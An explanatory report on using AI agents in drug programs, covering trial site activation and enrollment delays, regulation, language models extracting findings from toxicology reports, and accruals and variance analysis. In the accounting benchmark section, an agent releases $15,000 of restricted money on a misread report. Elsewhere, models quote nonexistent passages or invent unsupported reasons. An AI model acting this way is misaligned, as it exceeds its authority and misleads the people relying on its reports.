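The company responsible for a trial, the sponsor, starts by asking hospitals and clinics how many suitable patients they see and whether they are running competing trials. The answers tend to be optimistic. A doctor who wants to take part may count everyone with the disease, including people the entry criteria exclude. The sponsor or its contract research organization (CRO) can compare the answers with how many patients each hospital enrolled in earlier trials.

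Several jobs then run in parallel at each site. The hospital's lawyers negotiate a contract that sets the payment for each visit and procedure and specifies who pays if the trial injures a patient. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews the protocol and the consent form. The pharmacy arranges storage for the drug, and the CRO trains the staff. A site can't enroll anyone until all of this is done, which commonly takes several months. Many American trials use one central IRB for most of their sites. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but a problem at that IRB delays every site that relies on it.

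Some of the work also has to be redone when the protocol changes. *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact on Clinical Trial Performance* (Getz and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, found that 76% of protocols had at least one amendment. Putting an amendment into effect took 260 days on average, and for 215 days different sites were working from different versions. An agent could help by tracking which version each site has approved, a dull job that people easily get wrong.

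Cannon, an executive at Thermo Fisher, which owns the CRO PPD, told PharmTech (2025) that some Phase III programs need to open hundreds of sites in a very short time. Cannon expected a partnership with OpenAI to help with opening sites, consent forms and quality checks. So OpenAI was already working on site opening a year before it bought Orchestra, but with a contractor, which has more detailed records for each site than a drug company usually gets.

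### How late sites delay enrollment

Suppose a trial needs 40 patients and has ten sites, each of which enrolls 0.5 patients a month. Together they enroll 5 a month, so enrollment takes 8 months. Now suppose four of the sites open 3 months late:

- patients enrolled in the first 3 months = 6 sites × 0.5 × 3 = 9
- patients still needed = 40 − 9 = 31
- time for all ten sites to enroll them = 31 ÷ 5 = 6.2 months
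- total enrollment time = 3 + 6.2 = 9.2 months

Four of the ten sites are 3 months late, but enrollment finishes only 1.2 months late because the other six keep enrolling. The four late sites would have enrolled 6 patients in those 3 months, and all ten sites together need 1.2 months to enroll that many.

A delay of this size is hard to see in the enrollment figures because patients arrive unevenly. If they enroll at random at an average of 5 a month, the time needed to enroll 40 has a standard deviation of about 1.3 months. Four late sites therefore delay enrollment by about as much as ordinary random variation does. After 3 months, the company would have about 9 patients instead of the expected 15, but even with every site open, it would have 9 or fewer about 7% of the time.

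Individual sites are even harder to judge. A site that averages 0.5 patients a month has a 22% chance of enrolling nobody in its first 3 months. If all ten sites averaged that rate, an agent that flagged every site with no patients after 3 months would wrongly flag about two of them on average.

### What an agent would have to watch

Warnings are more useful before the sites open. Suppose the four late sites belong to the same hospital group, and its lawyers object to the clause about injured patients. The CRO's tracker lists all four contracts as "in negotiation", which looks normal. An agent that could read the emails might notice that they are all stuck on the same clause, and that one phone call between senior lawyers could settle it.

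| What to watch | Where the news may first appear | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Emails from the hospital's lawyers | No reply for three weeks, or one disputed clause at several sites |
| Ethics approval | Letters from the IRB and its meeting calendar | The application will miss the next meeting |
| Site staff | The CRO's visit reports | The coordinator who was to run the trial has left |
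| Drug shipments | Depot and customs records | The drug will arrive after the planned opening |
| Screening, once a site is open | The CRO's weekly log | Patients agree to take part but fail the entry tests |

An early warning is valuable because the usual remedy is slow. In the example, the company could add two backup sites that also enroll 0.5 patients a month each. If each takes 5 months to open, the benefit depends heavily on when the company starts:

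| Company starts opening the backups | Backups begin enrolling | Enrollment ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before enrollment begins | Month 3 | Month 8.2 |
| Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 8.7 |
| Month 3 | Month 8 | Month 9.0 |
| Never | Never | Month 9.2 |

Starting to add two sites 2 months before enrollment begins recovers nearly all the lost time. If the company waits until month 3, when the shortage of patients is obvious, it still pays for both sites but gains only about a week. Acting early would require the agent to detect the contract problem before any site had enrolled a patient, and the manager to believe the agent's warning.

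The main obstacle is probably access to the information. The hospital's lawyers write to the CRO, which may not want to pass on news that makes it look slow. A drug company that wants an agent to watch site contracts should probably secure a right to each site's records when it hires the CRO. Weekly counts of how many people each site has screened and enrolled are enough, so the company doesn't need patients' names.

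### Supplying the drug before it expires

Slow enrollment can also mean that the drug expires before the last patients finish treatment. Suppose that each patient in the example takes the drug for 6 months, and that the batch expires 14 months after enrollment begins. On the original schedule, the last patient joins at month 8 and finishes at month 14. With four late sites, the trial has only 34 patients at month 8. The other 6 join later and will need the drug after the batch has expired, for up to about five weeks.

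The company could make another batch, or extend the expiry date by testing stored samples to show that the drug stays good for longer. Both take time, and the CDMO may not have a free production slot, as with the failed batch described earlier. The clinical team may consider a delay of 1.2 months harmless, but an agent with access to both the enrollment forecast and the expiry dates could warn the manufacturing team months in advance.

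The company also has to decide how much to send to each site. If it sends too little, a patient may arrive for a dose the pharmacy doesn't have, and if it sends too much, the excess expires on the shelf. Small sites are especially wasteful because in a placebo-controlled trial, every site needs both drug and placebo in stock before its first patient, even if it never enrolls a second. Sponsors already use software that assigns treatments and orders supplies when a site's stock falls below a set level, so an AI agent has little to add to routine resupply.

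An agent could also bias a blinded trial by revealing who is getting the drug, which patients and their doctors must not know. Even an accurate and helpful message could do this, such as one telling the clinical team that a site is running short of active vials because three of its four patients are taking them. An agent with access to unblinded supply data should therefore report only to people who are allowed to see that data.

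### How often trials run late and what a delay costs

The best-known figures on late enrollment come from a 2013 Tufts report on roughly 150 international trials run by industry. It found that 89% of trials eventually enrolled enough patients but typically took nearly twice as long as planned. In the average trial, 11% of sites enrolled nobody and another 37% enrolled fewer patients than planned. In the ten-site example, one site that never enrolls anyone would lengthen enrollment from 8 months to 8.9, nearly as much as opening four sites 3 months late, so choosing sites well may matter about as much as opening them on time.

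Other studies counted trials that never reached their enrollment target. *Unsuccessful trial accrual and human subjects protections* (Carlisle, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2015) examined 2,579 Phase II and III trials that closed in 2011 and found that 19% had either stopped because of poor enrollment or finished with less than 85% of the planned number of participants. Walters and colleagues (2017) reviewed 151 publicly funded British trials and found that only 56% reached their final target. The typical site enrolled 0.92 patients a month. The results differ partly because companies can add sites and money when enrollment is slow, while publicly funded trials often can't. Because all of these trials are old, the figures are better evidence that late enrollment is common than of its exact rate in 2026.

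Software vendors and consultants long put the cost of a delay at $600,000 to $8 million a day, often without a clear source. Smith, DiMasi and Getz of the Tufts center calculated new figures in *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (2024), using sales of more than 600 drugs launched since 2000 and the budgets of about 400 trials. They estimated that a day's delay cost about $500,000 in lost sales, and that a day of running a Phase II or III trial cost about $40,000.

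By these figures, the 1.2-month delay in the example, about 37 days, would mean $18.5 million in lost sales and $1.5 million in trial costs. But the company loses sales only if it would have had a drug to sell. If this is a Phase II trial, the Citeline success rates given earlier imply a 14% chance of approval (0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92), which reduces the expected loss of sales to about $2.6 million. Those sales are also years away, and the company would have had to spend money to make and market the drug.

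The $1.5 million is probably too high as well, because a 40-patient trial is smaller than most of the trials used to calculate the average. Part of the budget also depends on the number of patients and visits, which slow enrollment doesn't change, so the company mainly pays for extra weeks of staff time and CRO management. For a small biotech, the more serious danger may be running out of money before the results arrive, which an industry average doesn't capture.

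A day's delay also doesn't always cost a full day of patent-protected sales, because US law can extend a drug's patent, within limits, to make up for part of the time spent in trials and review. For many programs $500,000 a day is therefore too high, though a company with a likely best-seller in Phase III could lose far more. A vendor that multiplies $500,000 by every day it claims its software saves is exaggerating the savings.

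### Who is responsible for delegated work

The main international standard for running trials is the good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and industry groups agree on common rules. ICH adopted the main part of the latest version, E6(R3), in January 2025. The European Union began applying it that July, and the FDA published it as guidance in September. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that doesn't follow it needs to be able to justify that to inspectors.

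Under E6(R3), a sponsor can hand trial work to a CRO or another service provider but keeps ultimate responsibility for it. The sponsor must check that the provider is suitable, put the division of work in a written agreement, and oversee the important activities, including any the provider subcontracts. The provider must tell the sponsor about incidents that could affect patients' safety or the trial's results.

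Under American regulations, a sponsor can transfer legal obligations to a CRO in writing, and the CRO then answers to the FDA for them. The sponsor keeps any obligation that the document doesn't list.

This means a sponsor can't blame an agent. If an agent overlooks a CRO's report that one site has been giving patients the wrong dose, the sponsor has failed to oversee the trial, just as if an employee had left the report unread. E6(R3) also requires sponsors to make sure that computer systems work as intended, to control who can use them, and to keep a record of changes to trial data, with more effort where an error could affect patients or results. Under this approach, a tool that decides which safety reports a physician reads first needs far more checking than one that predicts when a hospital will sign its contract.

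In January 2025, the FDA issued separate draft guidance on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It covers AI that produces information for the FDA's decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA recommends that companies define exactly what they use a model for, judge the risk from how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be, and then collect evidence that the model is reliable enough for that use.

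The draft excludes AI that a company uses only for operational efficiency, such as managing internal workflows or allocating resources, as long as it doesn't affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study's results. Most of the work that Mills attributes to Orchestra's agents, such as tracking timelines, seems to fall under this exclusion, though the final version could change it. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, but these are too broad to determine which scheduling tools would be excluded.

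The exclusion depends on what the agent's output affects, so it could cover some of an agent's tasks and not others. Forecasting when a site will open is operational. But if the same agent recommends skipping a monitoring visit because the site is busy, and nobody then notices that the staff are measuring blood pressure incorrectly, it has affected the reliability of the results. A company therefore has to check whether the exclusion applies each time it gives the agent a new task, not only when it buys the software.

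## Reading study reports to track progress

Orchestra claimed in its b2match entry that its software read scientific reports to assess progress toward milestones and built a store of company knowledge for answering strategic questions. Mills reports that Orchestra and OpenAI both wanted agents to connect scientific findings with the decisions and next steps a drug needs.

Orchestra does not seem to have published anything on how its software read reports, whether it cited the passages it relied on, whether a person had to approve its conclusions, or how often it was wrong. The method below is general practice, and Orchestra's may have differed.

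### From a PDF to a verdict

Someone first has to write down what would count as success, such as a minimum safety margin. When a report arrives from the CRO, an agent could then go through these steps:

1. Find the report that belongs to the milestone, and make sure it is the final version and not a draft.
2. Extract the result, with its unit and the conditions it applies to.
3. Compare the result with the written criterion, using ordinary code for any arithmetic.
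4. Record the exact passage and page that the result came from.
5. Mark the milestone in the plan as met or not met, which may move later dates.
6. Pass the case to a person if a value is missing, if two parts of the report disagree, or if the criterion is open to interpretation.

Bayer and Roche have each built software that extracts information from old animal-safety reports and cites its source, which Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *From archive to resource*. Bayer's system splits each report into short passages, searches for the most relevant ones, and gives them to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a form to fill in. The model must leave a field blank if the text doesn't support an answer, and the software then searches again for that item. Roche's system isolates the main body of the report and asks GPT-4.1 about one item in one section at a time. Both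 systems return the supporting words with their page and section.

Updating the plan requires a rule for when a value read from a study report conflicts with the company's records. Bayer lets the new value replace the old one for some items, but only lets it fill gaps for items its staff had recorded more reliably. Only filling gaps seems right for milestones. An agent could then fill in an empty status, but if the status it read differed from a toxicologist's entry, it would have to raise the difference with the toxicologist.

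### A "well tolerated" drug that misses its milestone

Suppose a company plans to give people 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. Its milestone requires an animal study to show no harmful effect at ten times that dose, or 50 mg/kg. A CRO tests three doses in rats and writes in the summary of its report that the drug was "well tolerated". The results table, some 40 pages later, has more detail:

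| Dose in rats | Multiple of the human dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg/kg | 2 | No effect |
| 30 mg/kg | 6 | Slightly heavier livers, which the CRO did not consider harmful |
| 100 mg/kg | 20 | Damaged liver cells in 7 of 20 rats |

The no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose without harm, is 30 mg/kg. That is only six times the human dose, so the drug has not met the milestone.

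An agent that relied on the summary could easily get this wrong. "Well tolerated" may be true, since every rat could have survived and eaten normally, but the criterion depends on a dose, which the phrase doesn't specify. A better agent would look for the NOAEL, do the division, and send the toxicologist both passages because they seem to conflict.

The toxicologist would notice that nobody had tested 50 mg/kg. Harm begins somewhere between 30 and 100 mg/kg, so the drug might well be harmless at 50. The company could run another study that includes that dose. It could also raise the margin to ten by cutting the human dose to 3 mg/kg, if that is still enough to treat the disease. Real NOAELs also depend on which doses researchers test. *CSL-Tox*, a comparison of short and long animal studies, found that when a drug's NOAEL was higher in the longer study, it was usually because researchers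 had tested higher doses.

Someone also has to judge whether heavier livers are harmful. If the company's toxicologist, unlike the CRO, decided they were, the NOAEL would drop to 10 mg/kg and the margin to two. Software can collect such findings for an expert to judge. *PretoxTM* (Corvi, Díaz-Roussel and colleagues, 2025) does this with effects that toxicology reports attribute to the drug.

Comparing doses by body weight is a simplification, because small animals tend to clear drugs faster than people do. To allow for this when choosing a first human dose, the FDA recommends dividing a rat dose by about 6.2. A rat dose of 30 mg/kg is then equivalent to about 4.8 mg/kg in people, slightly less than the planned human dose of 5 mg/kg. Real programs usually compare drug levels in the blood. If 30 mg/kg gave the rats a total exposure of 90 units and 5 mg/kg was expected to give people 30, the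 margin would be three. Before the first trial, the human exposure is a prediction, and the CRO's report may not include it, in which case the agent would need a second document. The criterion should specify which comparison to use, since the same study can give a margin of about one, three or six.

### How accurately models read long documents

Bayer first tested its system on 205 reports, looking for 44 items in each, such as the strain of rat and the dosing schedule. An expert needed about 25 minutes per report. The software took 1.6 minutes, not counting the time people spent checking its answers and refining its instructions.

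Vieira-Vieira and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, which falls when the system misses a value in the report, and precision, which falls when it gives a wrong or unsupported value. Both averaged about 96%. The team then tested the system on 39 reports that they had not used to refine the instructions. For the 28 items that Bayer's database already covered, recall averaged 99.1% and precision 95.1%, so roughly one answer in 20 was wrong or unsupported.

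These figures somewhat overstate how well the model performed, because Bayer combined the model's readings with values already in the database and counted partly correct answers as correct. But the database alone did much worse on the first 205 reports, with an average recall of 82%. Because a company's existing records may be worse than it thinks, it should compare such software with them when deciding whether to trust it.

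Accuracy on some items was also far below the average. Only a third of the answers on anesthesia method in Bayer's first test were right. Roche's system, tested on 202 reports, always got the laboratory's name and location right, but 27% of its answers about the anesthetic used before blood sampling were wrong. It sometimes confused the anesthetic with the drug used to kill the animals. It also misread "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" as naming Mauritius as the supplier. All of these items describe how a study was run, so the tests don't show how well either system would find a NOAEL.

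*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026), from Imperial College London and Cambridge, tested how well seven models extracted numerical results from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein. The researchers repeated each reading five times. GPT-5.5 did best, with 95.7% of items correct. The top three models averaged 92.6% and the other four 86.4%.

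GPT-5.5 got 99.5% of the binding figures right, but the seven models together identified which form of the protein a figure belonged to only 80.7% of the time. In the dose example, the equivalent mistake would be copying 30 mg/kg correctly but attaching it to the wrong study. Some of the hardest papers had tables whose constants contradicted the text, and two were scans in which text conversion had corrupted the exponents. A misread exponent can make a dose wrong by a factor of ten or more.

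Older models had more trouble extracting results than background facts. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which covered 36 studies, ChatGPT-4o extracted 82% of the background items without error but only 64% of the outcomes. Outcomes are probably harder because a clinical study reports many similar numbers for different groups and dates, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one. This pattern seems to be the opposite of what Romanov and colleagues found.

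The exact error rates go out of date quickly. In the calcium test, DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.2. Models newer than these would probably make fewer mistakes, though the same kinds of items may still be the hardest.

A test on hospital records gives more reason to worry that an agent won't hand over its doubtful cases. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) compared a model's answers with 4,715 answers that experienced staff had agreed on. The model was right 89.6% of the time. Its accuracy averaged 96.1% on simple questions about medications and events, but 62.0% on questions about when events happened. In the main part of the study, it declined to answer only 1% of the questions, far fewer than it got wrong. The software around the model therefore needs its own rules for when to involve a person, such as when the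 summary conflicts with a table.

### What a 2% error rate means

If a company received 40 reports a year and its agent read five values from each with 98% accuracy, the agent would misread about four of the 200 values each year.

People make mistakes at a similar rate. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a clinical research assistant copied 185 items from each of 49 ultrasound reports and got 98.4% right, beating three locally run models. At that rate, 200 readings would contain about three mistakes.

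The error rate is higher for verdicts than for single values. If a verdict depends on all five values and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. So about four of the 40 verdicts would depend on at least one misread value.

Some of these mistakes won't matter. If the agent reads 30 mg/kg as 31, the drug still misses the milestone. A false "not met" usually does little harm either, because someone will open the report to find out what went wrong. A false "met" is more dangerous because people rarely investigate good news. The company may pay the CDMO for a trial batch before anyone looks at the table, and every later date in the plan will be based on the assumption that the study succeeded.

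### What citations and checks catch

*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that language models sometimes quote passages that don't exist. Software can easily catch this by searching the report for the exact words and rejecting the answer if they aren't there. A page number also lets a toxicologist check the 30 mg/kg figure in a minute. At Bayer and Roche, the citations helped experts see whether the model had used the wrong section or misinterpreted the right one.

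But an agent that cited "well tolerated" as proof of success would pass the automatic check, because the phrase appears on the cited page.

Checking a citation also won't show whether the agent missed a study. Suppose the CRO in the example had also tested the drug in dogs and found a NOAEL of 60 mg/kg, twelve times the human dose. An agent that found only the dog report would mark the milestone as met and cite the correct table. Toxicologists normally go by the more sensitive species, here the rat, but someone checking the citation would see nothing wrong. The remedy is to list the studies each milestone requires and have the agent withhold a verdict until it has read them all.

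The evidence for using a second model as a checker is poor. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which a model reviewed extracted data containing planted errors. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of 40 swapped entries, and it gave page numbers in support of the swapped entries. A newer model might do much better, but a company should test it with planted errors before relying on it.

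Romanov and colleagues recommend running the same extraction at least five times and taking the majority answer. Across their seven models, 19.2% of items were right in some runs and wrong in others, and such disagreement is a useful sign that a person should check the item. Another 4.4% were wrong in all five runs. Repetition can't fix those errors, and when every run gives the same wrong answer, it may look more reliable than it is.

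Human checks work best when the reviewer knows the program and reads more than the highlighted passage. Random spot checks often miss rare mistakes. If 200 readings contain four mistakes, a random sample of 20 will miss all four about 65% of the time. Reviewers also get bored when 49 answers out of 50 are right.

It makes more sense to choose what to check by how serious a mistake would be. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* proposes something like this for medical reviews, with three tiers of data according to how difficult and risky they are to extract. In a drug program, a toxicologist could check every verdict on a safety milestone and leave the room temperatures to the software. Checking forty verdicts a year at 15 minutes each would take 10 hours, which even a small biotech can manage. For the most important verdicts, the toxicologist should read the report before seeing the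 agent's answer.

### The company knowledge store

Orchestra gave no examples of the strategic questions its knowledge store could answer. A new program lead might ask, for instance, why the company chose a dose of 5 mg/kg three years ago, when the person who chose it has since left. The usual technique for answering such questions is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. If a memo explains the dose, the system can save the lead days of asking around. If nobody wrote the reason down, the system should report that it found nothing, but the model may instead generate a plausible reason that no document supports.

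Large drug companies have built stores of this kind for themselves. Bayer's PRINCE holds decades of safety studies. *From data silos to insights* (Vieira-Vieira, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes how it grew from a search tool into a system of agents that can search the text of reports and turn questions into database queries. *From Archives to Decisions* (2025) describes DiscoVerse, which answers questions using more than four decades of confidential drug research and links its answers to their sources. Its developers had experts judge the answers blind, because automatic scores were a poor guide to whether scientists would find the answers useful. So what Orchestra offered was feasible in 2025, though a biotech with one drug has a much smaller archive to search.

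Database queries matter because text search is bad at questions that cover all of a company's programs. Finding every program with a safety margin below ten, for example, requires a figure from each one. A search returns the passages that match best and may miss a report with unusual wording. It is safer to extract the margin from each report as it arrives and keep the figures in a table.

A table of extracted figures also preserves any mistakes. If the agent wrongly recorded the rat study as a success, anyone who looks up the drug's safety in the store will see the wrong result and may have no reason to open the original report. Facts can also go out of date without a new study. If the company cuts the human dose from 5 to 3 mg/kg, the drug meets its milestone, but the store still contains old memos that give the dose as 5 mg/kg. The store therefore has to record which decision replaced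 which, and recalculate the margin when the dose changes.

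## Comparing spending with the plan

Orchestra claimed in its b2match entry that its software connected to accounting systems and produced variance analysis, which compares actual spending with the budget and explains the difference. It gave no example of the output, and none of the tasks that Mills lists for the agents involve spending. Orchestra wrote in *Senior Platform Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from January, that it needed systems that could handle "complex financial modeling" and extract signals from meeting transcripts, documents and operational data. The engineer would also help it work toward SOC 2, an outside audit of how a software company protects its customers' data. Orchestra had therefore probably not completed that audit yet, which may have made some finance departments reluctant to connect their ledgers.

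### Why invoices are a poor guide

Contractors often bill weeks or months after doing the work. A hospital that sees a trial patient in March may send its claim to the CRO in April, and the CRO may put it on an invoice in May. Some contracts pay only at milestones, such as the tenth patient's enrollment, so the CRO sends no invoice while enrolling the first nine. Others require a large deposit, which makes spending look too high until the CRO has done work worth that amount.

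When a company adds a hospital or an extra scan to a trial, the CRO prices the addition in a change order, an amendment to the contract. Work sometimes starts before both sides have signed it, and the finance team may not hear about it until the bill comes.

Companies warn investors about this uncertainty. In an annual report excerpted in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), one company says its contracts with CROs and CDMOs include costs that are hard to predict because they depend on factors such as the number of patients and sites. Another company, whose filing is also on edgar.tools, pays partly according to how long patients stay in its trials and says it can't estimate its future costs with certainty.

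The people who know how much work has been done are mostly in the clinical and manufacturing teams, and they may not know the contract prices. The CRO knows both, but BDO's *5 Reasons Clinical-Stage Biotechs Need Simplified Accrual Management* says a biotech needs an independent view of these costs for its accounts and audit. BDO, an accounting firm that sells software for tracking these costs, says companies usually use spreadsheets.

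### Separating late work from overspending

Under American accounting rules, a company generally records the cost of contracted research when the contractor does the work, whatever the date of the invoice. So at the end of each month, the finance team estimates the cost of work that contractors have done but not yet invoiced, and records it as an accrual. When the invoice arrives, the team replaces the estimate with the invoiced amount.

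An accrual corrects the total but doesn't show whether the company got as much work as it had planned for the money. Earned value management, a method the US Department of Defense developed in the 1960s, answers that with three quantities and two variances calculated from them:

- planned value (PV) = the planned cost of the work that was due
- earned value (EV) = the planned cost of the work that was done
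- actual cost (AC) = the actual cost of the work that was done
- schedule variance = EV − PV
- cost variance = EV − AC

A negative schedule variance means that work is late, and a negative cost variance means that it cost too much.

Suppose a CRO was scheduled to do $1.2 million of work in a quarter. It did work that was budgeted at $0.9 million but cost $1.0 million, and it has invoiced $0.7 million.

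| Comparison | Calculation ($ million) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Budget minus invoices | 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 | Apparently $0.5 million under budget |
| Actual cost minus invoices | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | $0.3 million to accrue |
| Schedule variance | 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 | Work worth $0.3 million is late |
| Cost variance | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | The work done cost $0.1 million too much |

The apparent saving of $0.5 million consists of $0.3 million that the CRO hasn't billed and $0.3 million of work it hasn't done, minus the $0.1 million overspend. If the finance team records the accrual but makes no other adjustment, the company still looks $0.2 million under budget. A chief executive might spend that money elsewhere, although the company will need it, and more, when the CRO catches up.

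The cost variance does not show whether the overspending will continue. On a contract with a total budget of $6 million, the final cost will be $6.1 million if the extra $0.1 million was a one-off. If work budgeted at $0.9 million keeps costing $1.0 million, the final cost will be $6 million ÷ 0.9, or about $6.7 million.

To choose between these forecasts, someone has to find the cause of the cost variance. If the CRO raised its price per visit, the company is overspending and probably will again. If the company asked for an extra scan, it is getting more work, and the budget should include it. Adding $0.1 million of scans to both the work due and the work done raises PV to $1.3 million and EV to $1.0 million. The cost variance is then zero, but the CRO is still $0.3 million behind schedule. The company should also keep the original budget, because a series of approved changes could hide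 how expensive the trial has become.

EV also depends on how the company counts unfinished work. Suppose $0.2 million of the $0.9 million is credit for a report that the CRO has drafted but not finalized. A stricter company might give no credit until the report is final. EV would then be $0.7 million, and the quarter would look $0.5 million behind schedule and $0.3 million over cost. Either rule can work, but figures calculated under different rules can't be compared.

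Schedule variance is also a poor measure of delay because it is in dollars. The $0.3 million of late work might be routine data entry with months of float, or it might include a cheap test that the next trial can't start without. Schedule variance also returns to zero once the CRO finishes all the work, even if it finishes a year late, so a program manager still needs the critical path to judge delays.

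### Which steps need a language model

| Step | How to do it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the invoices | Query the ledger | $0.7 million |
| Find the planned cost of work due | Arithmetic, once the budget has prices and dates | $1.2 million |
| Find out how much work the CRO has done | Read progress reports and visit logs | Work budgeted at $0.9 million |
| Find out what that work cost | Read the contract and change orders, then multiply | $1.0 million |
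| Calculate the accrual and both variances | Subtraction | $0.3 million, −$0.3 million and −$0.1 million |
| Explain the variances | Read the correspondence and ask people | A price rise, for example, or an extra scan |

A connection to the accounting system supplies the first figure and perhaps the second. Software that compared only those two would report that the company was $0.5 million under budget. If the finance team had already recorded the accrual, the ledger would show $1.0 million, but the software still couldn't distinguish late work from savings. Orchestra's claim to read scientific reports is therefore as relevant here as its claim to connect to accounting systems. It is unknown whether its software combined information from both sources.

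Some of the reading doesn't need AI either. If the CRO sends a monthly spreadsheet of patient visits, ordinary software can multiply them by the contract price. A language model is more useful when the evidence is in prose, such as a scanned change order or a call transcript in which the CRO mentions starting work at two extra hospitals. The model then has to judge whether anyone agreed to pay for that work. As with scheduling, ordinary code should do the sums. The model should give a source for each quantity and price it extracts, and a person in finance should approve the entry.

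### How long the cash will last

Most small biotechs have nothing to sell yet and rely on investors' money. They need to know their runway, the time until that money runs out, because it determines when they have to raise more and whether they will have trial results to show by then.

Suppose the company in the example has $6 million in the bank after paying the $0.7 million of invoices. It plans to spend $0.4 million a month on the CRO and $0.2 million on everything else. Its runway depends heavily on which figures it uses:

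| Basis of the estimate | Cash available | Monthly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last quarter's invoices | $6.0 million | $0.43 million | 13.8 months |
| The original budget | $6.0 million | $0.60 million | 10.0 months |
| All work done, late work and higher costs | $5.4 million | $0.64 million | 8.3 months |

The last row subtracts the $0.3 million the company already owes and $0.33 million for the late work at the new, higher cost. It assumes that the CRO catches up, then works at the planned pace at that higher cost. If the trial's results are due in nine months, the company would have a month to spare under the budget, but its money would actually run out about three weeks before then. Late invoices would keep cash in the bank a little longer, but only by leaving bills unpaid.

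If the CRO never catches up, the company spends more slowly but waits longer for its results. The longer runway is then no advantage, because the company still has to pay its staff while it waits.

A company that believes it has almost 14 months of cash left may put off raising money, which often takes six months or more. It could then have to sell shares at a low price because investors know it urgently needs cash. Stopping the trial may not save much. The first company on edgar.tools can cancel its CRO and CDMO agreements by written notice, but the second may have to pay penalties if it ends some of its agreements early. An agent that could find such clauses quickly would help a company decide what to cut.

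The estimate also affects what a company tells investors. American rules require management to assess whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for a year after it issues its accounts. In the example, going by invoices would lead management to the wrong conclusion. Rigel, which already sells medicines, states in its *Annual report* that its money will last at least 12 months, and it lists research accruals among its critical accounting estimates. Jennifer Kyle, the chief executive of Condor, says in BDO's *Automating and Simplifying Accrual Management for Clinical Stage Biotech Companies* that biotechs worry about whether auditors will accept their method. That worry is reasonable, though Condor sells software to address it.

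### Tests of agents on accounting work

The most relevant test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), covers both variance analysis and accruals, though not specifically for drug companies. It gave nine models 160 tasks, written by accounting experts and set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. For each task, an agent received a short request with no list of files and had to find the relevant documents, 7.5 on average. Another model graded each answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria and agreed with human experts on 97.1% of them.

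Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly led on variance analysis with 57.2%. The hardest category was schedules and accruals, where agents had to calculate costs and carry balances into the month's accounts. The best score there was 51.0%.

The agents were also inconsistent, which is a problem because a finance team can't use an accrual that changes each time the agent calculates it. Each model tried every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got a perfect score at least once on 21.5% of tasks, the most of any model, but no model got a perfect score all eight times on more than 2.6%. A perfect score is a strict standard, since an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 14 criteria would get one only about half the time.

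Benchek and colleagues examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% of them, depending on the model, and none of the attempts failed because the model misused software. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. In a drug program, an agent might similarly treat a remark in a meeting transcript as a signed change order.

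In a sample task about a law firm, Muse Spark 1.1 found that two records showed a balance of zero. It concluded that the firm should relabel three entries but did not need to change any amounts in its ledger. It missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the firm had recorded in the wrong account, and it hadn't opened the document with the rule for those fees. A biotech's budget and ledger could similarly agree only because both omitted a change order.

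These scores probably understate how well agents would do routine bookkeeping, because the researchers chose tasks that three earlier models did badly on. They also left out tasks that required asking someone a question, which is often the quickest way to find out what a CRO has done. Scores have since risen. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives a top score of 71.5%, but on 100 tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56.4%. Mercor, which built the test with the finance-software company Ramp, still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Mercor sells datasets made by the same network of experts, so it benefits if AI developers think their models need more training.

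*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tested 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets, found a similar pattern. Misreading or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the erroneous attempts by Claude and GPT agents, while problems with building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. Some agents paid a full monthly salary twice a month, and one misstated a company's cash by about 47 million. Better models seem to have mostly eliminated the mechanical errors, so a biotech should mainly check how the agent interpreted the contract.

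### How errors build up over months

The Mercor test covers each company at a single month-end, so it doesn't test what happens when an agent relies on its own earlier entries. AccountingBench, which the AI company Penrose published in 2025, had agents keep a real software company's books for a year and compared the results with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% after the first month, but errors compounded and the balances were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models are now old, so the size of the error is out of date, but newer agents' errors can compound in the same way.

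If one accrual is $10,000 too low, the next correct invoice fixes the total. Other errors grow each month. If an agent misses a change order that adds $20,000 a month, and the CRO bills for it only at the end of the year, the accrued total is $20,000 short after one month and $240,000 after twelve. Because every month has the same mistake, the monthly figures look steady, and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

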